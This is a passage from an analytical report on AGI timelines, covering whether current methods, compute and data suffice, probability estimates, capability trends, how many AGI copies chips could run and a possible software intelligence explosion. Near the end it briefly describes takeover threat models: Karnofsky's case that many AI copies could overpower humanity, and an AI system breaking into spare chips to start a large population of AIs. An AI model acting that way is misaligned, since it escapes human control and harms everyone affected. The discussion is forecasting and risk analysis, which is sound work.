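LeCun's alternative may count as a known method. In 2025 Meta published V-JEPA 2, a model of the type he recommends. After training on more than a million hours of video and then about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move unfamiliar objects. Even if language models alone are not enough for AGI, the scenario could still come true if combining one with a larger version of V-JEPA 2 were enough. Planning at several levels at once, from moving a hand to spending a month on a project, remains unsolved, and LeCun doesn't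 claim to have a finished method for it.

Good evidence is scarcer for physical understanding than for software. Live Science describes GPT-6 Astra producing three-dimensional designs and circuit-board layouts, but OpenAI chose those demonstrations. GDPx includes hardware design and materials science, which require some physical understanding, but a low score there may reflect many other weaknesses. Models are probably improving, but nobody has measured this as carefully as METR has measured software work. A better test would be to show models videos of ordinary objects in new arrangements and ask them what happens next, including after an action that the video doesn't show. If models still scored well below children after developers trained them on ten or a hundred times as much video, LeCun's objection would look much stronger.

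## How likely the scenario is

The scenario requires that a developer has enough computation, enough data and methods that can turn them into AGI, and that no war, law or financial crash interrupts the work first. It can't be more likely than the least likely of these four conditions. How much less likely it is depends on whether the conditions tend to be met together.

### Multiplying the conditions

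Suppose the chance of enough computation is 0.8, the chance of enough data is 0.8 and the chance that known methods suffice is 0.5. If these are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32.

If the three conditions are not independent, the same three probabilities are consistent with an overall probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, and computation falls short in 20 of them, data in 20 and methods in 50. If no future has more than one shortfall, the scenario fails in 90 and succeeds in 10. If computation and data fall short only in futures where methods also do, it fails in 50 and succeeds in 50.

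The right figure for this example is probably above 0.32, because a method that learns from fewer examples needs both less data and less computation. It also makes little sense to ask whether there is enough computation for a method that would never work. A forecaster can avoid both problems by estimating the conditions in order, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(all three) = P(methods) × P(computation | methods) × P(data | methods and computation)

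This calculation is correct whether or not the conditions are independent. If the methods have a 0.5 chance of working, and their success would raise the chances of the other two conditions to 0.9 and 0.95, the chance that all three hold is about 0.43.

The possibility of outside interruption, by contrast, lowers the estimate. Governments have more reason to restrict AI systems as the systems improve, so an interruption is most likely when everything else is going well. A 0.9 chance that nothing interrupts the work would reduce the estimate from 0.32 to 0.29 if interruption were independent of the other conditions, and to less if it were more likely when those conditions are met.

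### A forecast of less than 1%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, applied this kind of arithmetic to ten steps. The probability of each step is conditional on the steps above it having succeeded. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
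|---|---|
| Somebody invents algorithms for AGI | 60% |
| Somebody invents a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
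| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives 0.4%. The estimate includes a learning step because people acquire many skills over years, through feedback on one action after another. AlphaZero could play 44 million games in nine hours, while the self-driving company Waymo had spent 14 years collecting experience on real roads.

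The forecast is pessimistic mostly because of how it defines transformative AGI, which must do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at about human cost and on a large scale. AGI as this report defines it may be expensive, needs no robots and exists as soon as one developer has trained it. Removing the steps on running costs, robots and mass production raises the product of the probabilities to about 9%. The last five steps also matter less, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect AGI itself to provoke much of the regulation and conflict, and neither can stop a training run that has already finished. Removing those five steps as well raises the figure to 24%.

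The 24% estimate allows 20 years for somebody to invent the algorithms, which is a reason to put the odds lower for known methods alone. But the forecast dates from 2023, when its authors saw rapid progress on only a limited number of narrow tasks and no clear roadmap to AGI. Models have since learned to reason and to work as agents, so 60% for the algorithms now looks cautious.

A common objection is that multiplying the probabilities of many stages underestimates the probability of the outcome. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Silver reached by multiplying six stages at roughly 50% each. People who do this tend to avoid probabilities near 1, forget that success at one stage makes later ones easier, and overlook other routes to the same outcome.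 The number of stages alone also changes the result, since five stages at 90% each give 59% and ten give 35%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but say that their steps are general enough to cover many routes to AGI and that they adjusted later probabilities for the success of earlier steps. For example, they assume that a world on course for AGI would build chip factories and power stations far faster than the world of 2023 did.

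They may not have adjusted the probability of mass production enough. They think that chips would be easy to produce if AGI needed little computation, and running costs below $25 an hour would be strong evidence that it did. Given such costs, 46% looks low. But raising it to 100% would only bring the total to 0.9%, so this objection alone doesn't overturn the forecast. The forecast differs from others mainly in what it requires AGI to do and in how much computation it assumes. Its estimate of the brain's computation, 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, is at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure.

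### The trend in capabilities

People who think the scenario likely usually point to the record. AI has improved steadily for years, and whenever one source of progress ran low, developers found another. The best single measure of the trend is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, much as the *Rosetta Stone* study did. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

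1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting all the models and benchmarks together makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

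According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen in a nearly straight line since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, by 14 points a year. Models without reasoning training had gained 6 points a year. Epoch AI's line, fitted to models released up to June 2026, predicted a score of 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% interval of 162 to 171. GPT-6 Astra came out that day, and Epoch AI soon afterwards put its score at 166. The close match is partly luck, because scores can shift by a point between editions of the index.

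No score on the index corresponds to AGI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that scores can overstate usefulness because benchmark makers need tasks that a program can mark, so they select clear-cut tasks and leave out messy ones.

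The index is therefore good evidence of whether progress has stalled, but not of how far away AGI is. If the benchmarks don't test the abilities that matter for AGI, the index could keep rising in a straight line for years while AI systems still lack them.

### Predicted walls

Since 2022, commentators have repeatedly said that AI was about to stop improving or already had. In March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. GPT-4 appeared a year later, and the index has since risen by 40 points. The title was wrong as a forecast of the next few years. However, Marcus's main claim was that scaling would not lead to AGI without new architectures, and nothing since has refuted it. He has also cited models' use of code interpreters as evidence for his view that neural networks need help from symbolic programs.

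Other warnings were about data. In 2022 Epoch AI projected that developers would run out of high-quality text before 2026. Training runs kept growing past that date by using filtered web pages, and Epoch AI moved its median date to 2028, though the supply of text is still limited.

The most serious case was the apparent slowdown in pretraining at the end of 2024. In December, Ilya Sutskever told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet. Two months later OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest model. It scored 137.6 on the index, lower than the 142.7 scored by o1, which was released ten weeks earlier. Many observers took GPT-4.5 as proof that making models bigger no longer helped much.

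On the index, however, GPT-4.5 was about two points above Epoch AI's trend line for models without reasoning training. Pretraining was still producing its usual gains, though at a high price, and reinforcement learning had overtaken it. Their effects are hard to separate completely, since developers may have trained some of the later models on text generated by reasoning models.

Critics said much the same about GPT-5 in August 2025, because it seemed a smaller step than they had expected from its name. It scored 150.0, and the trend line was at 150.1 on its release date. OpenAI had released several models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so users had already seen most of the improvement before GPT-5 came out.

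Predictions that AI progress would stall have therefore done badly whenever they included a date or a specific test, as LeCun's claim about the object on the table did. Broader claims that current methods will stop short of AGI have not been proven wrong, but that would require someone to build AGI with those methods.

Optimists have a poor record as well. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected 31 predictions, made between 1940 and 2023, of when self-driving cars would arrive. They judged 27 too optimistic, and it was too early to judge the other four. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. These forecasters had seen impressive demonstrations and underestimated how long it takes to handle rare cases reliably. Waymo now sells driverless rides in several American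 cities, so the usual mistake was about timing, as it was for many of the predicted walls. The trend reading allows only five years, so a delay like the one in self-driving would make it false.

### Were the replacements new ideas?

The record of one source of progress replacing another partly counts against the scenario. If each replacement was a new idea, the field has depended on new ideas, and a developer restricted to known methods would have fallen behind.

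If nobody had developed reasoning training and non-reasoning models had kept to their own trend, the top score in September 2026 would have been about 145 instead of 166. Reasoning models passed 145 in spring 2025, so reasoning training added the equivalent of about 17 months of progress at the newer rate. The estimate is crude, because the older trend also includes improvements in method.

How much reasoning contributed to the acceleration is somewhat uncertain. Epoch AI finds that the index's top score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. It also finds that progress on METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October. Epoch says only that the acceleration roughly coincides with reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Its longer report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, also used METR's software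 tasks and a composite of mathematics benchmarks. Programs can check the answers in both, so the strongest evidence for faster progress comes from the kind of task on which reinforcement learning works best.

Whether these replacements count against the scenario depends on the reading. Most of them, including reasoning training, were refinements that a laboratory could have planned. Researchers published a method for training a neural network on human preferences in 2017, five years before ChatGPT made it famous. Large sparse language models also date from 2017. The last clear breakthrough was the transformer, also in 2017, and known kinds of work have been enough to keep the trend going since then, which supports the trend reading.

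It gives little support to the strict reading. A developer limited to the methods of early 2024 would have had the components of reasoning training but no working way to combine them. Someone who adopts nothing newer than the methods of 2026 will probably also fall behind, unless later improvements turn out not to matter.

Even if we read the record as a trend, it is short. Developers have needed a replacement only a few times since GPT-3, and people remember those occasions because the search succeeded. Earlier searches took much longer. Neural networks with several layers existed by the late 1960s, but for decades the field lacked the data, computation and training techniques to make them work well. The timing of reasoning training was also convenient, because base models had just become good enough to produce some correct chains of reasoning. The next shortage may be of reliable feedback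 on work that nobody can check quickly, and no replacement for such feedback is in use yet.

### How soon a missing idea might arrive

If AGI does need a new idea, the scenario is false, but AGI might not come much later. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) argues this with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Applied to the wait for a discovery, it assumes that the present is a random moment between the last advance and the next. If *t* years have passed since the last one, the chance that the next arrives within *x* years is

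*x* / (*t* + *x*).

The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is 3/(9 + 3), or 25%. Modern deep learning is about 16 years old, so the chance of an advance as important as deep learning within five years is 24%. Alexander matches these two kinds of advance to the views of two critics. LeCun expects AGI to use deep learning without being a language model, while Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

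Alexander regards these figures as cautious, because the number of AI researchers is growing unusually fast and AI may soon help them. He also expects a new method to spread more quickly than the transformer did. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, mostly because developers had to scale up, and the data centres now exist. If scaling stops working, he predicts a few months of confusion while laboratories try proposals they already have, before progress resumes where it left off.

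The formula uses a single number and leaves a wide range of waiting times plausible. In 1983, 16 years after the date Alexander gives for the multi-layer perceptron, it would have given the same 24% chance of a comparable advance within five years. By his dates, modern deep learning arrived 27 years later, and the formula would have given a 37% chance of waiting at least that long. The result also depends on which advances are counted as comparable. For an advance as large as the reasoning methods of 2024, the formula gives a 71% chance within five years.

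A more basic problem is that AGI may need a particular idea, which the next advance as important as the transformer might not provide. That advance could make training ten times cheaper without giving models any better way to learn on the job. If two ideas are missing, researchers would have to find both. Some people are looking for alternatives even while language models keep improving. LeCun left Meta to do so, and his approach has not yet overtaken language models.

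Some evidence supports Alexander's expectation that AI will speed up the search. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, up 62% from September. In a survey of its researchers, the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best agents for three months. Epoch AI found that 6% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 credited AI with a substantial research contribution. But OpenAI also says that people remain central to its research. Faster experiments should help researchers find a new learning method, but they would help less than the spending suggests if researchers are short of good ideas to test.

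Alexander's argument is mainly a reason to take short AGI timelines seriously, but part of it bears on the scenario. If laboratories already have written proposals detailed enough to build from, and one of them works, then the method was already known. A published proposal would satisfy even the strict reading, although nobody had tried it at full scale by 2026.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

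Laboratory leaders and surveys answer different questions, so they disagree less than they seem to. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, comes closest to addressing whether known methods are enough. He gives roughly even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing. He defines AGI as having all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, including the kind of creativity that produces a new scientific theory. That is a higher standard than doing almost all cognitive tasks as well as skilled humans, so his odds that known methods could meet the lower standard might be somewhat better than even.

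Sutskever told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an "age of research", now with much bigger computers. He expects current methods to keep improving but to level off before they produce a system that learns as well as a person. He still thinks such a system is only 5 to 20 years away, which puts his earliest date at about 2030. He also runs a company, Safe Superintelligence, whose appeal to investors depends on the need for new research.

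In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that if the exponential trend in AI capabilities continues, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. His argument depends mostly on that condition. He cites a decade in which the trend held, which is evidence that it will hold a little longer, but he doesn't show that present methods can supply every missing ability. Anthropic also raises money on the expectation that they will, which gives Amodei a financial interest in the prediction.

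Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that his company knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it. In 2026 he bet that researchers would find a new architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats this as a retreat. But in the words Marcus quotes, Altman describes how large a gain remains to be found without saying that AGI depends on it. Both statements could be true if known methods lead to AGI slowly and a better architecture would lead there faster.

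The survey that sceptics cite most often appeared in a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). About three quarters of its 475 respondents, most of them academics, thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. This is sometimes misreported as three quarters of experts thinking that language models can't lead to AGI, but the question was about likelihood and wasn't limited to language models. It also didn't define "current approaches". A respondent who expected AGI to come from language models with better memory and more reinforcement learning could have answered "unlikely", even though the trend reading allows both. The result is still a reason not to treat the methods as nearly certain to suffice, though it is better evidence on the strict reading than on the trend reading. Respondents had also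 seen little of what reasoning models could do by the time the report came out.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AGI would exist, using a very demanding definition. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. These forecasts include AGI that depends on any number of new ideas. A system could also meet this report's definition many years earlier.

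The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in 2025, forecasts when AI will automate programming and then AI research. Its April 2026 update estimated that METR's time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. In its model, automated researchers speed up the discovery of better methods, so the forecast could come true through a new method even if existing hardware, available data and known methods were not enough to train AGI.

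Of these views, only those of Hassabis, Sutskever and the AAAI respondents directly concern whether known methods are enough. They range from even odds to considerable doubt. The forecasts with dates also depend on how quickly somebody might find better methods.

### Estimates for each reading

The probabilities given below for the four conditions are judgements based on the evidence so far, not measurements. Each assumes that the conditions above it hold.

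| Condition | Strict reading | Trend reading, to autumn 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Known methods would produce AGI at some scale | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Developers can reach that scale | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| There is enough suitable data | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Nothing interrupts the work first | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| All four | 0.05 | 0.2 |

The estimate for the trend reading starts from Hassabis's even odds. His stricter definition of AGI is a reason to raise it, and the AAAI survey is a reason to lower it. The estimate for the strict reading starts lower because that reading excludes later refinements. The two readings differ most on computation. Under the strict reading, the largest realistic training run would use 20 to 200 times as much computation as Grok 4, and later gains in efficiency could not increase its effect. Under the trend reading, a run could reach 140 times Grok 4's computation even if spending stopped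 rising in 2028, and better methods would multiply its effect. The strict reading also has less suitable data, since developers cannot commission new practice tasks. Its one advantage is that a war, a crash or a new law is less likely to intervene within a single year.

The estimate for methods matters most, because informed people disagree about it most. With the other numbers unchanged, a 0.2 chance that known methods are enough would put the trend reading at about 8%, and a 0.7 chance would put it at 29%. Even if known methods were certain to be enough, the figure would be only 41%, because AGI might need more computation than developers can assemble by 2031. AGI by that date is more likely than this scenario, because someone could also find a missing idea in time.

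## How many copies could run and how fast change could come

A developer that has trained AGI can use the same chips to run many copies of it. The computation used to train a model is enough to generate about three times as many tokens as the model was trained on, so a model trained on 40 trillion tokens could generate 120 trillion. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that a person thinks the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, 120 trillion tokens would match the thinking of two million people over a working year.

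Holden Karnofsky reached a much larger number in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). Adapting Cotra's framework, he assumed that a human-level system would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run. The training compute could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or several hundred million copies for about a year each. That many copies would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky wanted to show that AI no smarter than people could still overpower humanity if enough copies worked together against it.

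His number is so large because he assumed that training would take 10³⁰ FLOP, which is 2,000 times the estimate for Grok 4. If training AGI took only as much compute as Grok 4 and each copy still ran at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the training compute could run about 160,000 copies for a year. The compute from a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP could run about 63 million.

### Copies on a million chips

It is more useful to start from the chips that a developer has, because it may own many more than it used for training. The number of copies that can run at once is

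chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per second).

A developer with a million H100-equivalents could run 5 million copies of a model with 10¹² active parameters at once, if each copy produces 10 tokens a second. The model needs 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token, so each copy uses 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. At 10% utilisation, a reasonable figure for generating text, the chips do 10²⁰ useful FLOP per second. Ten tokens a second is about 450 words a minute, slightly faster than the 380 words a minute that Epoch AI uses for human thought.

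A million H100-equivalents is a realistic number, which OpenAI passed during 2025, according to Epoch AI. The other assumptions are less certain, and changing one at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | Copies running at once |
|---|---|
| None | 5 million |
| 5% utilisation | 2.5 million |
| 30% utilisation | 15 million |
| 200 billion active parameters | 25 million |
| 10 trillion active parameters | 500,000 |
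| 100 tokens a second | 500,000, each ten times as fast |
| All 30 million H100-equivalents installed worldwide | 150 million |

#### Long reasoning

A copy may need many more tokens than a person to do the same work. Epoch AI notes that a person thinks about 30,000 tokens in an hour, while GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million on METR tasks that take people an hour. The chips in the example generate 4.3 trillion tokens a day. If an AGI needed as many tokens as a person, that would be enough to do the work of 18 million people on eight-hour days. If it needed as many as GPT-5, the figure would be between 540,000 and 5.4 million people. If it needed 100 times as many as a person, the figure would be 180,000.

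#### Memory

The calculation counts only arithmetic, but each copy also needs chip memory to store the text it is working with. Otherwise, the chips would have to process all of that text again before each new step. Agents reuse a lot of text, and Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85% of the tokens agents use on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, come from text the model has already processed.

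A million H100s have 80 million gigabytes of memory, or 16 gigabytes for each of the 5 million copies, minus what the model itself takes up. If each token of context takes up 100 kilobytes, a copy with a context of 262,000 tokens needs 26 gigabytes, so at most 3 million copies fit. Developers can fit more by moving a copy's context to cheaper storage while the copy waits for a test to finish or a web page to load.

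Newer chips have more memory and faster connections. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian article on Epoch AI's index of agent capacity, reports that Nvidia's GB300 should run eight times as many agents as the older H200. In a check with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the throughput the index predicted. Moving to Nvidia's next chip, the VR200, should bring a gain of only about 2.2 times.

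#### Other estimates

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million digital workers (90% interval 400,000 to 300 million), though they could do only the tasks that GPT-5 could do. Epoch compared the 19 trillion tokens that GPT-5 was probably generating each day with the number a person would think and the number GPT-5 needed for METR's tasks. OpenAI was generating over four times as many tokens as in the example with half as many chips, mainly because GPT-5 is probably a much smaller model, with 50 to 300 billion active parameters.

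Dividing OpenAI's computation by the brain's rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would have given only about 100,000 workers. The results differ so much because each method counts something different as one worker, and neither count is clearly right for AGI. A year later, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimated that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once with frontier models, or billions with efficient open ones.

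Some forecasters expect fewer but faster copies. Extra speed helps more than extra copies when each step of a project depends on the previous one. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a model could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, though slow software or the physical world may hold them back.

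The effect of running many copies depends on what each copy can do. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate that developers could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 in parallel, each producing ten words a second. GPT-4 did not have the effect of 300,000 skilled employees because it couldn't finish most of their work. AGI could do that work, including AI research.

### Acceleration by software alone

If AGI runs on existing chips, some researchers expect further progress to be very fast even if nobody builds another chip. Their argument has five premises:

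1. AGI can do the work of AI researchers.
2. Existing chips can run many more copies of it than there are human researchers. Epoch AI puts the combined staff of the frontier laboratories at around 10,000.
3. More research effort finds better methods sooner.
4. Better methods let the same chips run more copies, or more capable ones.
5. Those copies join the research, and the process repeats.

Progress could slow down even if a machine can design better machines, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. The statistician I. J. Good disagreed, writing in 1965 that such a machine would "unquestionably" bring about an intelligence explosion.

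Whether progress speeds up depends on the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If effort doubles every year and efficiency quadruples, *r* is 2. When copies on a fixed stock of chips do all the research, effort doubles each time efficiency does, so progress accelerates if *r* is above 1.

Suppose that efficiency first takes eight months to double and that doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of research. If *r* is 2, the next three doublings take 5.7, 4 and 2.8 months. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes eight months. If *r* is 0.5, the next three take 16, 32 and 64 months, and progress soon becomes hard to notice. When *r* is 2, the doubling times never add up to more than about 27 months, which would allow unlimited doublings in that time. That is impossible, so even a strong acceleration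 has to end, and the dispute is about how far it would go first.

Past progress gives a rough estimate of *r*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) takes algorithmic efficiency to have tripled each year while research inputs also roughly tripled, which puts *r* at about 1. That is too close to the threshold to tell whether the true value is above or below it. Using the higher estimates of algorithmic progress would put *r* above 1, but undercounting the research behind that progress would also push the estimate above 1.

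Tom Davidson works at Forethought, a research group that studies how the world might handle a transition to advanced AI. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), he and Tom Houlden estimated how fast AI would progress after it had fully automated AI research. They gave about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. These odds are judgements about several uncertain quantities, including *r*, but they show that someone who takes the argument seriously can still expect limited acceleration.

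### What could hold the copies back

#### Computation for experiments

However many researchers there are, a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments. Economists often describe such a case with a formula in which two inputs partly substitute for each other. With equal weights, it is

research output = [½ × *L*^ρ + ½ × *K*^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where *L* is the number of researchers and *K* the computation for experiments, both relative to today's level. When ρ is below zero, a shortage of either input limits the whole. If ρ is −0.2 and the number of researchers grows without limit, *L*^ρ shrinks to zero and output approaches (½)⁻⁵, or 32 times today's level. This matches Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which calculates that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

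A 30-fold speed-up would still fit ten years of software progress into four months. The ceiling also depends heavily on ρ. It is less than sixfold if ρ is −0.4 and about 1,000-fold if ρ is −0.1. Cunningham and colleagues report that one attempt to measure how well researchers and experiments substitute for each other at AI companies was inconclusive.

Better methods ease the shortage of computing power because they let the same chips run more experiments at a given level of performance. They would ease it less if important improvements showed up only in the largest training runs, because thinking faster would not let researchers do more of those runs.

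#### Dividing the work

It may also be hard to give millions of researchers useful work, since two teams that discover the same algorithm achieve no more than one would. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that standard growth models leave out this limit and assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try out each change before they can plan the next.

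Some steps in AI research must also happen in sequence, including those within each training run. And copies of one model tend to share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Unlike people, the copies could start with the same knowledge and share code and results without years of training, so Trammell expects the switch to AI researchers to bring a large one-time gain in how many can work together. After that, the pace of progress depends on how quickly they get better at dividing up the work. The original argument holds if they improve as fast as their numbers grow. If they improve more slowly, the acceleration is weaker, or progress settles at a faster but steady rate.

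Experiments with today's agents suggest that this limit could be severe. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam finds that many agents working in parallel get through a list of problems faster but can't solve much harder problems, though he concedes that he has less data than he would like. But many people attribute OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, to a large swarm of agents. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed time to make a small language model train more efficiently, to find the group size at which extra agents stop helping.

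#### Uneven progress

Copies might improve only some parts of the training process. If training had two necessary parts that each used half the computation, and AI made one of them need almost none, the total would fall by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until an unimproved part becomes the bottleneck. AI may help most where results are quick to check, such as making code run faster on a chip, and least with new network designs. AGI should be able to work on every part, but it would still run out of easy gains in some. For example, code that already runs at half the maximum speed a chip allows can become at most twice as fast.

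### What laboratories have measured

AI already does some AI research, so the loop may have started before AGI. Cunningham and colleagues estimate its present strength by multiplying three quantities:

returns to research × gain in research effort from more capable AI × gain in capability from more efficient algorithms.

Progress in AI capabilities can keep accelerating without more people or chips only if the product of the three quantities is above 1. They put the first at 1 and the third at 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the product to exceed 1, the second must be at least about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain has been about 9% a point since coding agents appeared, which makes the product about 0.6, too low for the acceleration to sustain itself.

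At the recent rate of 14 points a year, 15% a point would compound to about a sevenfold rise in research productivity every year. The estimate of 9% already implies more than a threefold rise, which is a lot to infer from the available evidence. Most of that evidence comes from the laboratories themselves:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to spring 2026 | About 8 times as many |
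| Productivity gain reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview | About fourfold |
| Productivity gain reported by technical workers in METR's survey | 1.4- to 2-fold |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute used for running coding models, over six months | 100 times as large |

None of these measures how much faster AI is improving. Agents may write more code than a person would for the same result, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. The estimate of the loop's strength would be half as high with a twofold productivity gain as with a fourfold one. The last figure shows how heavily OpenAI's researchers now use agents, but not how much the researchers gain from using them. It also suggests that research inputs have lately grown much faster than threefold a year. If efficiency has not grown as fast as those inputs, the returns to research are below 1 and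 the loop is weaker than the calculation implies.

But Cunningham and colleagues find that the gain from each point has been rising. In a 2026 note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, similarly finds that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

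The calculation is better evidence about 2026 than about a world with AGI. People still choose the research problems and correct much of the agents' work, which limits how much research would speed up if the agents improved. AGI would remove that limit, but the computation available for experiments would stay the same. How much experiments limit research therefore matters more for that scenario than how productive engineers are today.

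### Two ways AGI could arrive

Suppose the first AGI has 10 trillion active parameters and is barely small enough to train on the largest cluster. At 20 training tokens per parameter, training takes about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or most of a year on a million H100-equivalents. If the AGI also needs 30 times as many tokens as a person to do the same work, those chips can then run enough copies to do the work of about 60,000 people.

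That is a small number compared with the world's workforce but several times the staff of all the frontier laboratories combined. Research might speed up considerably, though training each new generation of models could take months. To use copies for other work on a large scale, the developer would have to divert chips from serving customers or build more data centres. Outsiders could follow much of this growth through chip orders, construction and electricity demand.

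Suppose that chips keep accumulating until somebody finds a method that trains AGI with 10²⁵ FLOP, half as much as GPT-4 used. A million H100-equivalents could finish the training run in about seven hours. If the model has 100 billion active parameters and needs no more tokens than a person, the same chips could run 50 million copies that day. Many companies and governments would have enough chips to train their own AGI.

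Change would be more abrupt in this second case because nobody would have to build anything before running millions of copies. Researchers could also test an improvement on a full training run in hours, so steps that must happen in sequence would cause much less delay. And a new method probably has many easy improvements left. The chips would already be in use when the method arrived, but their owners would have good reason to switch them to AGI if it earned more than their existing work.

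ChatGPT set off a milder version of this in 2022. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, vast amounts of text were digital, and most office work had moved onto computers. The world's AI computing capacity has since grown 1,000-fold. That growth took years because factories had to make the chips and companies had to build the data centres, both of which would already exist in the second case.

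In this scenario, known methods might reach AGI only with the largest training runs developers can afford, or a refinement that a laboratory could have planned might suddenly make training on existing chips much more efficient. Under the strict reading, that refinement would have to be a published method that nobody had yet tried at scale. If it were a breakthrough instead, the scenario would be false, but change would be just as abrupt. If known methods are enough, the first case is more likely, because training runs far above 10²⁵ FLOP have not produced AGI and a single refinement rarely cuts the computation needed a thousandfold.

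If existing hardware, data and methods are barely enough to train AGI, the main danger is that one or two companies control all of it. Governments would have some time to respond, but rivals would also see what was at stake and might be less careful as they tried to catch up. A thief who copied the model would not need the training cluster, since a few dozen chips could run one copy.

If AGI arrives after chips have accumulated, the main danger is that it spreads before anyone has tested it properly or agreed on rules. Limiting its use would also be harder. Karnofsky considers a world in which people cautiously run AGI on only a small share of the available chips, and quotes Carl Shulman's description of it as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Anyone who rented enough of the remaining chips, or an AI system that broke into them, could start a large population of AIs.

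The first case could turn into the second. If better methods let the AGI that barely fits run on a hundredth of the computing power, the same chips would do the work of 6 million people instead of 60,000. If efficiency tripled each year, this would take over four years. If the copies sped up the research tenfold, it would take about five months, and there would be no new data centres for outsiders to notice.

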